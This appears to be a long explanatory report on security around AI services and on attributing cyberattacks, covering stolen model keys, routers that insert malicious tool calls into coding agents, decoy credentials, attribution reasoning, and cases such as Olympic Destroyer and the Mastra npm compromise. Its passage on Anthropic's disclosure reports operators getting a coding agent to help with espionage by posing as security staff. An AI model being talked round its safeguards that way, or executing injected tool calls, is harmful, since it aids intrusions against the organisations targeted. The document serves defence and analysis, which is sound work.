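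Honeypots can't show how many real companies attackers have broken into, and the numbers depend on what a firm counts. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests that guessed a gateway's master key over about six weeks, but one program could have sent many of them. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes a decoy tool server that about 1,000 sources contacted between May and July. Only 24 of them went on to exploit it, so a firm that counted every visitor as an attacker would report about 40 times as many attackers.

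### Stolen access to models

LLMjacking means running AI models on somebody else's account, for personal use or to sell the access. Attackers usually start with a small test. In Wiz's honeypots, they asked for the list of available models or sent a one-line request for the model's name.

Much heavier use can follow. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers ran 100 million tokens (word pieces) through it, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If someone stole the shop's key, the shop's developer might see programming questions, models the shop never uses and requests from many addresses at once.

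A busy sale could explain a high bill, but it would also bring more customer conversations. The developer can compare the model company's usage records with the gateway's. If the model company has recorded far more usage, somebody is probably using the key outside the gateway. If the records match but customers account for only part of the traffic, the intruder may be coming through the gateway. A spending limit would reduce the damage in either case.

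An organised trade in this access already exists. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions against their honeypot in 40 days and identified a marketplace they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The sessions came from several actors, so the total doesn't measure the marketplace's size.

### Routers that alter the traffic

People who rent a router take a different risk, because its operator may be dishonest. Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free, by running a coding agent through each in a sandbox. Nine routers inserted malicious tool calls, including one of the paid ones.

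A short trial wouldn't have exposed all of the hostile routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes one that behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another acted only when an agent was working on projects in certain programming languages and running commands without asking for approval.

An honest router can also pass traffic to a dishonest one without the customer knowing. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected routers of their own, and other operators began sending customers' traffic through them. The researchers found 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions, and 401 of those sessions were running commands without approval.

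*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses from 20 routers. This doesn't contradict the earlier result from Liu and colleagues, who took most of their routers from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites and card or PayPal payments, and they sent simple, separate requests that might not have triggered an attack aimed at a working agent.

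Wu and colleagues did find other problems that a customer could check for. They asked each router 25 factual questions, five times each, and compared the answers with those from the official service. Seven of the ten cheaper routers gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. These routers might have substituted a cheaper model, but changing the instructions could have the same effect. The test also misses some substitutions. In simulations where a smaller GPT-6 model replaced GPT-6 Astra about a quarter of the time, it detected the substitution in only 4 percent of cases.

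Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, add a memory test. They give the model a fact early in a 25-turn conversation, change it midway and ask about it at the end. A wrong answer may mean that the router has dropped part of the conversation to save money. They also calculate what each request should cost:

cost = (n_in − n_cached) × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out

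Here n_in is the number of word pieces sent, n_cached is how many of those the service had already stored, and n_out is the number returned. Each p is the advertised price for that kind of word piece. The customer has to check the quantities as well as the prices. Five of the routers Wu and colleagues studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input word pieces than the official service did for identical requests. One router's bill matched the inflated count to the cent.

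None of these checks can prove that a tool call is genuine. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major model company that signs tool calls so that customers can detect changes. They tested a filter that allows only commands that use approved websites and packages. In their test, it blocked every ordinary attack and 1 percent of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the filter could always get past it. Buying access directly from the model company is safer, and the shop has little reason to buy it any other way.

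### Decoy credentials

Liu and colleagues also sent decoy credentials through the routers. Some were working Amazon keys that belonged to the researchers and had no other purpose. Somebody used these keys after 17 of the free routers had handled them. Another decoy was the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Either one router's operator or somebody else with access to the traffic emptied the wallet.

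An ordinary alarm has to distinguish a thief's use of a key from the owner's, so, like a scanner on a large registry, it can raise many false alarms even with a low error rate. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so almost no harmless events can trigger its alarm, and even a very simple alarm will usually be right.

A curious employee may cause a false alarm by trying the decoy key, as may the company's own security scanner by testing it. Backup software copies files without using the keys inside them, so an alarm that goes off when someone uses the key is more reliable than one that goes off when the file is read. The shop's developer could put a different decoy in each place worth watching, such as the gateway's settings and the order-database server's folder. The key that somebody uses would then show which place had leaked, though not who was responsible. If several routers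 handled a request, the alarm wouldn't show which one had copied the key.

Decoys might have helped in the Drift case. The intruder was searching support cases for Amazon keys, so a company could have put a decoy key in an old case and waited for someone to try it. Cloudflare's timeline suggests that the intruder tested some tokens, since the attempt on August 9 came three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account. But as of late August, Mandiant's investigations had not yet found anyone using the stolen credentials, so an unused decoy is weak evidence that nothing has been stolen.

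### Privacy and the logging of prompts

Decoys work without anyone reading customers' messages. A full log of prompts, by contrast, contains every message, including any addresses, medical reasons for a return or card numbers that customers typed. A thief who steals the log gets these details too, just as the Drift intruder got the passwords and tokens that people had pasted into support requests.

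OWASP suggests storing identifiers and hashes in place of some of the text. An analyst can use a hash to confirm that the assistant read a particular document, if someone kept the document, but can't use it to find an unfamiliar instruction in a deleted message. Hashes of short, predictable text also offer little privacy. For example, someone can hash every possible order number and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation makes this much harder.

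The shop could keep full prompts for 30 days, with card numbers removed and access limited to a few people, and keep records of tool calls and connections, without the messages, for a year. Thirty days would have covered Cloudflare's case, where 11 days passed between the first login and the warning, but not the GitHub intrusion at Salesloft, which began about five months before the thefts came to light. Keeping every customer's messages for that long seems hard to justify when account and connection records would be more useful for investigating that kind of break-in. If an alarm goes off, the developer can suspend deletion for only the conversations involved.

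## Weighing evidence about who is responsible

Logs and saved files can show what an intruder did. Working out who the intruder was takes up to three further judgements:

1. Several incidents are one actor's work, so they form an activity cluster.
2. The cluster is the work of a group that analysts already know.
3. A particular person, company or government directs that group.

A firm can correctly group attacks into a cluster and still be wrong about who was behind them. In the Drift case, Google only grouped the thefts into a cluster, while AppOmni went on to suspect the Chinese state. The shop could also stop at the cluster, because it would replace the same stolen keys whoever had taken them, and the developer could learn which traces to look for from other victims' reports. A government considering sanctions, however, needs to know who gave the orders.

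Rid and Buchanan point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. An analyst can work out from a malicious file how it got into the system, but can rarely determine the attacker's motive from the code.

### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it best supports | How hard it is to fake |
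|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic keys | One cluster | Hard if the intruder has to use the private key, easy if a copied public key is enough |
| Control servers | One cluster | Hard if one actor controls the server, but many criminals may rent the same one |
| Reused code | One cluster or a known group | Easy with public code, hard with code that nobody has published |
| Tradecraft | One cluster or a known group | Moderately hard, and easier once somebody has described the habits in public |
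| Working hours | A region | Easy, though tiresome to keep up for years |
| Language | A region | Easy |
| Choice of victims | A motive, which may suggest a sponsor | Costly, because the faker has to attack people of no use to them |
| Money flows | A person or sponsor | Hard if a company has checked who paid |
| Operator mistakes | A person | Easy to stage today, hard to backdate by several years |
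| Provider account records | One cluster or a person | Hard to alter, but intruders use stolen and bought accounts |

**Cryptographic keys.** Malware often encrypts the data it steals with a public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. If two malicious packages contain the same public key, one person can probably read what both of them stole. Anyone who analyzes the malware can copy its public key, but a thief who used someone else's key couldn't read the data they stole. A copied key would still work for someone who only wanted to frame a rival. A digital signature is better evidence, because a forger would have to steal the private key to make one.

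**Control servers.** Rid and Buchanan distinguish between servers that an attacker has hijacked, rented or owns. The owner of a hijacked server is usually another victim. A hosting company may have registration details and login records for a rented server, and a server that the attacker owns may lead to a physical location. But unrelated criminals rent servers from the same hosting companies, which could also explain the link between the fake OpenAI model and the trevlo campaign.

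Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared important parts of its code with Duqu, a later spying program. Because hardly anybody had access to that code, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. But even private code can mislead. The security firm FireEye described "digital quartermasters", suppliers who gave the same software to several groups. In such cases, shared code identifies the supplier but is weak evidence of who carried out a particular attack.

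An intruder's habits, or tradecraft, are useful evidence only if they are unusual. The Drift intruder and the October LiteLLM attacker both deleted records of their work, but that is no reason to link them, because most careful intruders do the same. It would be much stronger evidence if both had used the same odd sequence of commands with the same spelling mistake. Such habits may become rarer as intruders let AI models write their commands.

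**Working hours and language.** In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. The officers' control servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Careto, a spying program that the security firm Kaspersky exposed the same year, contained Spanish slang and traces of computers set to Spanish. Rid and Buchanan consider clues from working hours and language easy to fake but still worth collecting. Such clues are most useful for checking a suspicion that stronger evidence already supports.

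An attacker's choice of victims can suggest who is responsible. One spying program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would interest few ordinary thieves. The choice of victims is weaker evidence when an attacker has poisoned a public package, because the victims are whoever happened to install it. An analyst then learns more by studying the victims the intruder went back to, which might be only four of the 5,000 companies the malware reached.

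**Money flows.** Intruders pay for servers and domains, and criminals want to spend what they steal. Many cryptocurrency payments are public, but they identify a person only if someone, such as an exchange, knows who owns the wallet. A payment from a known group's wallet is stronger evidence of the group's involvement than a payment to it, because anyone can send money to a wallet but sending money from it requires its private key.

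**Operator mistakes** produce some of the best evidence about individuals. The operator of Silk Road, an illegal drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post containing his real email address. A CrowdStrike researcher traced the nickname "cpyy" through registration data to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album included pictures of an office, military hats and buildings, which the researcher matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. A matching photo album is much harder to fake than a nickname, because building one up would take a lot of foresight. Even so, Rid and Buchanan found that leading security firms disagreed about research into individuals, with FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical than others.

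**Provider account records.** Registries, code hosts and model companies can see which accounts share a device, a payment card or a recovery address, so their records can connect accounts that look unrelated from outside. However, the name on an account may belong to another victim, and outsiders usually can't verify what the records contain.

### How analysts organise the evidence

An analyst with 200 scattered traces needs some way of keeping track of what they show. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, proposed describing every step of an intrusion by its adversary, its capability, its infrastructure and its victim. The Drift thefts would look like this:

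| Feature | Drift thefts |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Unknown |
| Capability | Stolen tokens and a tool for exporting data from many companies |
| Infrastructure | Tor and Amazon addresses |
| Victim | Companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce |

The analyst gives each entry its own confidence value and looks for evidence to fill the empty entries. The analyst then uses one feature to find more of another, for example by searching other companies' logs for the same Amazon address. Steps in a single intrusion form a thread, and similar steps and threads form an activity group.

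Whether two incidents count as similar depends on the question. An analyst looking for incidents by the same intruder might give a lot of weight to servers and methods, while one looking for the author of the malware would care more about the code. The model also separates the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. They may be the same person, but if they aren't, even a full confession from the operator may not reveal who the customer is.

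Caltagirone and colleagues warn in a footnote that a wrong link can cause more wrong links. Suppose an analyst adds an unrelated theft to a group because both used the same shared hosting. That theft's tools become part of the group's description, so the analyst also adds the next incident that involves those tools. After a year, the group may look large and versatile mostly because it combines the activity of several groups.

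Rid and Buchanan also consider the organisation in which the analyst works. In their Q Model, technical staff work out how the intrusion happened, other analysts combine this with political and regional knowledge to test competing explanations, and senior officials ask who did it and why. Information goes in both directions, so a doubt about the motive can lead someone to re-examine the log files. Rid and Buchanan distrust fixed checklists and worry that analysts will find the culprit they expect. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

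Attribution can depend on the range of sources an investigation can use, which intelligence agencies call aperture. In the Moonlight Maze intrusions, which came to light in 1998, foreign spies had entered US military and research networks. Investigators started with the computer evidence, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. These sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A security firm with only the log files probably couldn't have done so.

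Unit 42 has published a more procedural framework, which roughly follows the three judgements. Its analysts usually need at least two related events to create a cluster, along with a written explanation of why the link is more than coincidence. Before promoting the cluster to a temporary group, they normally watch the activity for at least six months and map it to the Diamond Model. A permanent name requires high confidence, several pieces of evidence for each of the model's four features, and strong support from multiple reliable sources. A review board examines promotions. The process can be slow. Unit 42 first wrote about the Bookworm malware in 2015 and didn't complete the link to a group it calls Stately Taurus until 2025.

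The framework grades each item with the Admiralty System, which uses a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. Unit 42's own monitoring data starts at A for reliability. An internet address starts at 4 for credibility, "doubtfully true", because many unrelated services can share one and its users change quickly. An analyst can rate the address as more credible if, for instance, the malware's settings contain it and the malware is actively communicating with it. These defaults seem sensible, but they are still judgements. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* presents its scoring as a way to tie confidence to evidence instead of individual opinions, but choosing the scores still requires judgement.

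### What "high confidence" means

Unit 42 says it words its conclusions according to the standard used by US intelligence agencies. That standard has two scales, which are easy to confuse. One expresses how probable something is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% |
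| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

The other scale describes how well supported a judgement is. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information. An agency can therefore have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. Under the standard, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge them.

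Security firms also use these words, but they don't always say which scale they mean. A firm that has "medium confidence" that the culprit is Chinese might mean that the chance is about 60 percent, or that all the evidence points to China but comes from one source. A reader should also check which judgement the phrase covers, since a firm can be highly confident that the activity belongs to a particular cluster but have little confidence about which country is behind it.

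### Calculating the odds

A short calculation can expose mistakes that these words hide. Suppose an analyst suspects that a known group published a malicious package. The rule for updating that suspicion is:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

The prior odds express how likely the group's involvement seemed before the analyst considered the evidence. Each LR is a likelihood ratio for one piece of evidence:

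LR = P(evidence if the group did it) / P(evidence if somebody else did it)

A ratio above 1 supports the suspicion, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. We can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent, meaning that once we assume who did it, seeing one item doesn't make another more likely.

If an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that the group is responsible, the prior odds are 1 to 9. The malware contacts a server that the group has used before. The analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance of seeing this if the group is responsible and a 3 percent chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. The intruder's commands also resemble the group's, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 20 × 3, or about 6.7 to 1, which is a probability of 87 percent.

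The analyst then learns that the server's owner rents it to many criminals. The chance of seeing the server in somebody else's attack rises from 3 to 20 percent, so the ratio falls from 20 to 3. The odds are now 1/9 × 3 × 3, or 1 to 1, down from about 7 to 1.

| Situation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Few others use the server | 1/9 × 20 × 3 | 87% |
| Many criminals rent the server | 1/9 × 3 × 3 | 50% |
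| Few others use it, but the analyst counts it twice | 1/9 × 20 × 20 × 3 | 99% |
| Many criminals rent it, and the analyst counts it twice | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 75% |
| Few others use it, but the prior odds are 1 to 99 | 1/99 × 20 × 3 | 38% |

Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice. Two security firms may each report that the malware used the group's server, when the second firm only read the first one's report. An analyst who treats these as separate findings raises their confidence that the group is responsible from 87 to 99 percent, although the second report adds no evidence. Counting a time-zone setting and a set of file times separately is the same mistake if both come from the clock on one laptop.

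The formula also limits how much a clue can count if somebody might have planted it. If one in 20 other attackers would plant the clue, the chance of seeing it when the group is innocent is at least 5 percent, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, however well it matches the group.

Rid and Buchanan would probably object to this approach, because they argue that no technical routine can calculate an attribution and criticise the mathematics of the Diamond Model for suggesting too much precision. They are right that the ratios are mostly guesses, and nobody should publish a figure such as 86.96 percent. But the analyst in the example learned that the answer depends mainly on how many other people use one server, which an investigator can check.

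### Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. Within days, researchers had found clues pointing to several different culprits.

Cisco Talos, the research team of the networking company Cisco, went through them.

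| Suspect | Clue | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, a North Korean group | A similar file name and a nearly identical way of wiping large files | Published reports had described both |
| APT3, a Chinese group | 18.5 percent of the code matched one of its password-stealing tools | That tool was based on Mimikatz, which anybody can download |
| APT10, another Chinese group | A function for making encryption keys that researchers had seen only in its malware | A single function |
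| The authors of NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017 | Similar methods of stealing passwords and spreading | Some of these used public code and ordinary Windows tools |

Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and didn't allow a clear attribution. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* reached a similar conclusion, because small overlaps with many unrelated groups don't identify an author.

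One clue seemed much stronger than the others. Microsoft's software for building programs adds a hidden record, called the Rich header, to each file, listing the tools that produced it. Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. Few people knew about these headers, and Kaspersky had also found similar code, so it was natural to conclude that the same developers had built both programs.

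Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that toolset came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version. No normal build could have produced this combination, which meant that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

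The researchers found another copy of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its header looked genuine. If the timestamp is right, the attackers built this copy less than two hours after they struck the hotels in Pyeongchang, and Kaspersky thinks they forgot to forge the header because they were in a hurry.

The forged header shows why rarity alone isn't enough to identify an attacker. If nobody ever faked these headers, a perfect match would have had an enormous likelihood ratio. Once the forgery was clear, it became evidence that Lazarus was not responsible, because Lazarus had little reason to copy its own header into a file built with different tools. Lazarus could still have been attempting a double bluff, though that would have been an odd way to avoid suspicion.

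Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reported a possible link to Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. The attackers had used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM, both of which accept Bitcoin and had previously turned up in Sofacy's activity. Both companies have many other customers, and Kaspersky left the attribution open.

In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), two of them developed parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment describes the code as written to look like Lazarus's work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reports that prosecutors called this a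 failed "false flag".

If the charges are right, the resemblance to NotPetya pointed to the people responsible, although Talos was also right that it couldn't prove this. Kaspersky's lead would then have pointed to the right country but probably the wrong group, because analysts usually link Sofacy to a different GRU unit. The charges are accusations, and the department's announcement lists what each officer allegedly did but not how investigators connected him to it.

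### Clashing names and commercial motives

The same announcement lists four names that researchers had used for this group: Sandworm Team, Telebots, Voodoo Bear and Iron Viking. Security firms see different victims and draw a group's boundaries differently, so one firm's group may cover only part of another's.

Tables that match different firms' names for groups are useful, but they can make groups that only partly overlap look identical. If one firm ties Group X to a government and another decides that Group X is "also known as" Group Y, news reports may attribute all of Group Y's attacks to that government, including attacks the first firm has never examined. Different names can also lead analysts to count one incident twice.

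Firms have a commercial reason to name a culprit. Talos itself calls attribution "headline grabbing", and a firm that waits six months, as Unit 42 tries to, may find that a competitor has named one first. But Rid and Buchanan found that the most detailed public reports came from companies rather than governments, partly because the companies were trying to outdo one another. Kaspersky had an interest in publicity when it exposed the forged header, but readers didn't have to trust its motives because it published enough for others to repeat the comparison.

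### Evidence that nobody else can see

Organisations with the best evidence often publish the least. Talos notes that those with intercepted communications or human sources may be the least willing to share that evidence, since doing so could reveal how they collect intelligence. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, this secrecy leaves persistent questions about how states reached their conclusions.

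Governments can choose how much evidence to disclose, however. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran's hacking a few paragraphs later. Newspapers took this as an accusation, but he had offered no evidence for one. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers named six victim organisations and detailed what the officers had allegedly stolen and when. Rid and Buchanan think this made the US government more credible, even though the indictment contained fewer technical details than Mandiant's earlier report on the same army unit.

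Publishing a report can alert the attackers, who read these reports too. The people behind Careto dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky publishing its findings. Other victims could then use the findings to check their own systems, but the chance to watch the attackers for longer was lost.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The operators got the model to help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

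The report describes the stages of the attack in some detail, but it contains no file hashes, domains or addresses, and doesn't explain why Anthropic thinks the group is Chinese or works for a state. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as having "high confidence" in the attribution, a phrase that doesn't appear in the full report.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that defenders hadn't received a single indicator "or attribution hint". Indicators are a separate matter from attribution. They mainly help other victims, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, because an organisation that finds the same tools or addresses in its logs can infer that the same campaign reached it. A list of addresses might not have shown who was using them. Other critics doubted that the AI had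 worked as independently as Anthropic said, and one called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The AI's independence is reasonable to debate, but it has little bearing on the culprit's nationality.

The published facts support some of Anthropic's conclusions. The accounts apparently worked through one purpose-built system, which is decent evidence of a single cluster. Anthropic also saw signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams, which suggests an organisation of some size. But the operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so there was little private code to compare with a known group's. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, which would interest more than one intelligence service, and nothing in the report points specifically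 to China.

Anthropic may well have had better evidence. A model company can normally see how customers pay, where they connect from and what they ask for, and Anthropic may have been able to compare these records with information from the authorities. Outsiders can treat its statement as evidence, with a likelihood ratio that depends on how much more likely Anthropic would be to name China if China were responsible than if it weren't. That ratio is probably well above 1, because Anthropic had access to the accounts and would be embarrassed by a mistake. The statement still counts as one piece of evidence, however many newspapers repeated it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking. He would presumably have said this either way, so the denial has a ratio of about 1.

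Anthropic had reasons to withhold some details, including customers' privacy and the risk of revealing how it detects misuse. The risk of tipping off the operators was a weaker reason, since Anthropic had already banned their accounts. It says it shared information with affected organisations and the authorities, who may have received the missing indicators. But it could have told the public what kinds of evidence it was relying on. A phrase such as "payment records and connection addresses" would have revealed very little, and readers could then have judged whether such evidence would support a claim about a government.

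Anthropic disclosed more about a later case. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an actor called GTG-20006, whose targets included military intelligence in Ukrainian and European governments. The report gives some reasons for suspecting the Russian state: one operator spoke Russian and used the nickname "JackPoterz", and the methods and targets fitted Russian espionage. It adds that the attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. Publishing the nickname is an improvement because other researchers can search their own records for it. However, the language is easy to fake, and evidence can be consistent with several groups.

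## Two cases followed from first alert to suspect

In June 2026, an intruder added a malicious dependency to more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, an open framework for building AI agents. Two days later, Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group. In the other case, a group that calls itself TeamPCP published the tampered LiteLLM releases in March 2026. In August, Australian police charged two men they accuse of belonging to the group.

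### A release from the wrong place

Mastra's developers normally publish through an automated pipeline. Microsoft (2026) noticed that version 1.13.1 of the mastra package had come from a personal npm account, ehindero, with an address at the anonymous email service Tutamail. The only change from the previous release was a new dependency, easy-day-js, and Mastra's public source code had no matching change. The publisher, the new dependency and the mismatch with the source code were all reasons for an alarm.

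The malicious releases also lacked provenance records, according to the security firm SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). Mastra's pipeline produced these records, but the project didn't require them, so npm accepted releases without any. An installer set to require the records would have rejected every package in the attack.

The attacker made easy-day-js look like dayjs, a date library with about 57 million downloads a week. Its first version, 1.11.21, was a harmless copy. About 18 hours later the attacker published version 1.11.22, which added a script that ran during installation. The Mastra packages listed the dependency as "^1.11.21", and in npm the caret also allows any later version below 2.0.0. A fresh installation therefore fetched 1.11.22, while a reviewer who looked up the version named in the Mastra package found only ordinary date code.

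The script downloaded a program that stayed on the computer, checked the browser for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions, copied the browsing history and waited for further commands.

Socket's *140+ Mastra npm Packages Compromised in Coordinated Supply Chain Attack* lists when each package appeared and when Socket's scanner flagged it. The table combines these times with times from Microsoft and from Mastra's incident report, as reported in Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*.

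| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 16, 07:05 | The harmless version of easy-day-js appears |
| June 17, 01:01 | The malicious version appears |
| 01:07 | Socket's scanner flags it |
| 01:12 | The first malicious Mastra release appears |
| 02:36 | The last release on Socket's list appears |
| About 03:45 | Mastra's staff become aware of the attack |
| June 19 | Microsoft attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet |

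Socket's scanner raised the first alarm about easy-day-js five minutes before the first malicious Mastra release. Socket says its customers were protected from then on, but everyone else could still install the package. If npm had suspended it as soon as it was flagged, the Mastra releases would have had nothing malicious to fetch, though suspending every flagged package would also interrupt some harmless projects.

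### How many packages, and for how long

Reported counts of the affected packages range from 80 to 145. The lowest counts date from the first hours, when the attacker was still publishing. Later counts differ mostly in what they include.

| Source | Count | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Makari, in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* | 141 | The publishing period it gives ends at 02:00 |
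| Corneci (2026), in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* | 142 | Packages that Mastra republished in its repair |
| Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* | 143 | Its own breakdown, 139 plus two, comes to 141 |
| The Hacker News | 145 | Probably all the entries on Socket's list |

Socket's list has 143 entries after excluding two from before the first Mastra release, one of which is the malicious version of easy-day-js. Corneci prefers Mastra's figure of 142, but this counts the packages Mastra repaired, which may not be exactly the ones the attacker published. The true number is probably 142 or 143, and the difference has no practical importance.

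The reported times differ more. Makari and Chainguard say the attacker published from 01:15 to 02:00, and SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* accordingly describes a 45-minute window. Mastra's report, as Penligent relays it, says the publishing ended at 01:37. Likhith (2026), in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, gives 01:12 to 02:39, or 88 minutes. The longer period must be about right, because Socket lists individual times for more than 60 packages that appeared after 02:00.

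None of these periods measures how long users were exposed. The first malicious release had been available for about two and a half hours when Mastra's staff learned of the attack, and it was still available then. New users remained at risk until npm removed easy-day-js later that day.

Download figures are no better a guide to the number of victims. Likhith's combined total of more than 1.1 million a week is too low to be useful, since the same article gives 1.23 million for a single package. SecurityWeek's 8 million a week roughly agrees with Chainguard's 30 million a month. But these are ordinary download rates. As Corneci points out, a developer who had recorded exact versions in a lockfile, and installed from it, would not have received the malicious release.

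### The owner of the account

The ehindero account belonged to a "current, active Mastra employee", according to Mastra's incident report, as quoted by The Hacker News. Several firms had earlier reported that the owner was a former contributor whose access Mastra had forgotten to revoke. Corneci based this on npm's records, which show that the account published early versions of Mastra's core package in late 2024 and early 2025 and then stopped. Mastra's report is more reliable on this point because the company should know who works there. Employees no longer need their own npm accounts once a pipeline publishes everything, which would explain why the account stopped publishing.

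Analysts also learned from the correction that a compromised LinkedIn account had contacted the employee and maintainers of other well-known projects. The employee joined a call and clicked a suspicious link. An analyst who still blamed the forgotten account would have looked for an old leaked password and missed the connection with other attacks that began on LinkedIn.

Mastra had required a second factor for publishing but mistakenly allowed some tokens to bypass it. It has since removed the bypass.

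### Testing the "high confidence" attribution

According to the first reports, the attack strongly resembled an earlier one on Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. In both attacks, the intruder took over a maintainer's account, left the trusted package's code alone and added a dependency that imitated a well-known library. Both dependencies began with a harmless version, and both installation scripts deleted themselves. Makari adds that both scripts contacted servers at the same hosting company, Hostwinds, on the same port.

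Analysts had already attributed the Axios attack to North Korea. Corneci mentioned this but declined to name a culprit for Mastra. That was reasonable on June 17, because the Axios method had been public for more than two months and anybody could have copied it. A thief might have done so just because it had worked, without intending to implicate North Korea.

On June 18, Microsoft still had not named a suspect in its report. The next day it attributed the attack with "high confidence" to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. It said the servers and methods were consistent with the group's earlier activity.

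The updated report added that, on high-value targets, the attacker had used the first program to install a second remote-control program from separate servers. One server's name imitated Microsoft Teams. The attacker then set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a system folder and installed a service that started with the computer. Microsoft states that Sapphire Sleet had used this second program, its servers and the same methods in earlier campaigns.

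This could be much better evidence than the resemblance to Axios, because an imitator can copy a published method more easily than they can get a private program or access to somebody else's server. Microsoft published the program's hash, the domains and some of the commands. But it didn't identify the earlier campaigns or publish a matching hash or domain from one of them, so a reader can't repeat the comparison.

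| Claim | Public evidence | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| One actor published the malicious Mastra releases | One account added the same dependency to all of them within 90 minutes | Very little |
| The same actor attacked Axios | Matching methods and the same hosting company | Whether anything less easy to copy also matches |
| The actor is Sapphire Sleet | The second program's hash, domains and behaviour | That the group had used them before and that nobody else had |
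| Sapphire Sleet works for North Korea | Several firms' reports on a group active since at least 2020 | The evidence behind those reports |

The words "nobody else" matter most in the third row. In the odds calculation, a clue is stronger when fewer other attackers share it. Microsoft says that Sapphire Sleet had used the program but not whether other groups had it too, which it could have addressed in a sentence or two. It could also have named one earlier victim's case and given the hash of the program found there, which would have let other firms check their own samples.

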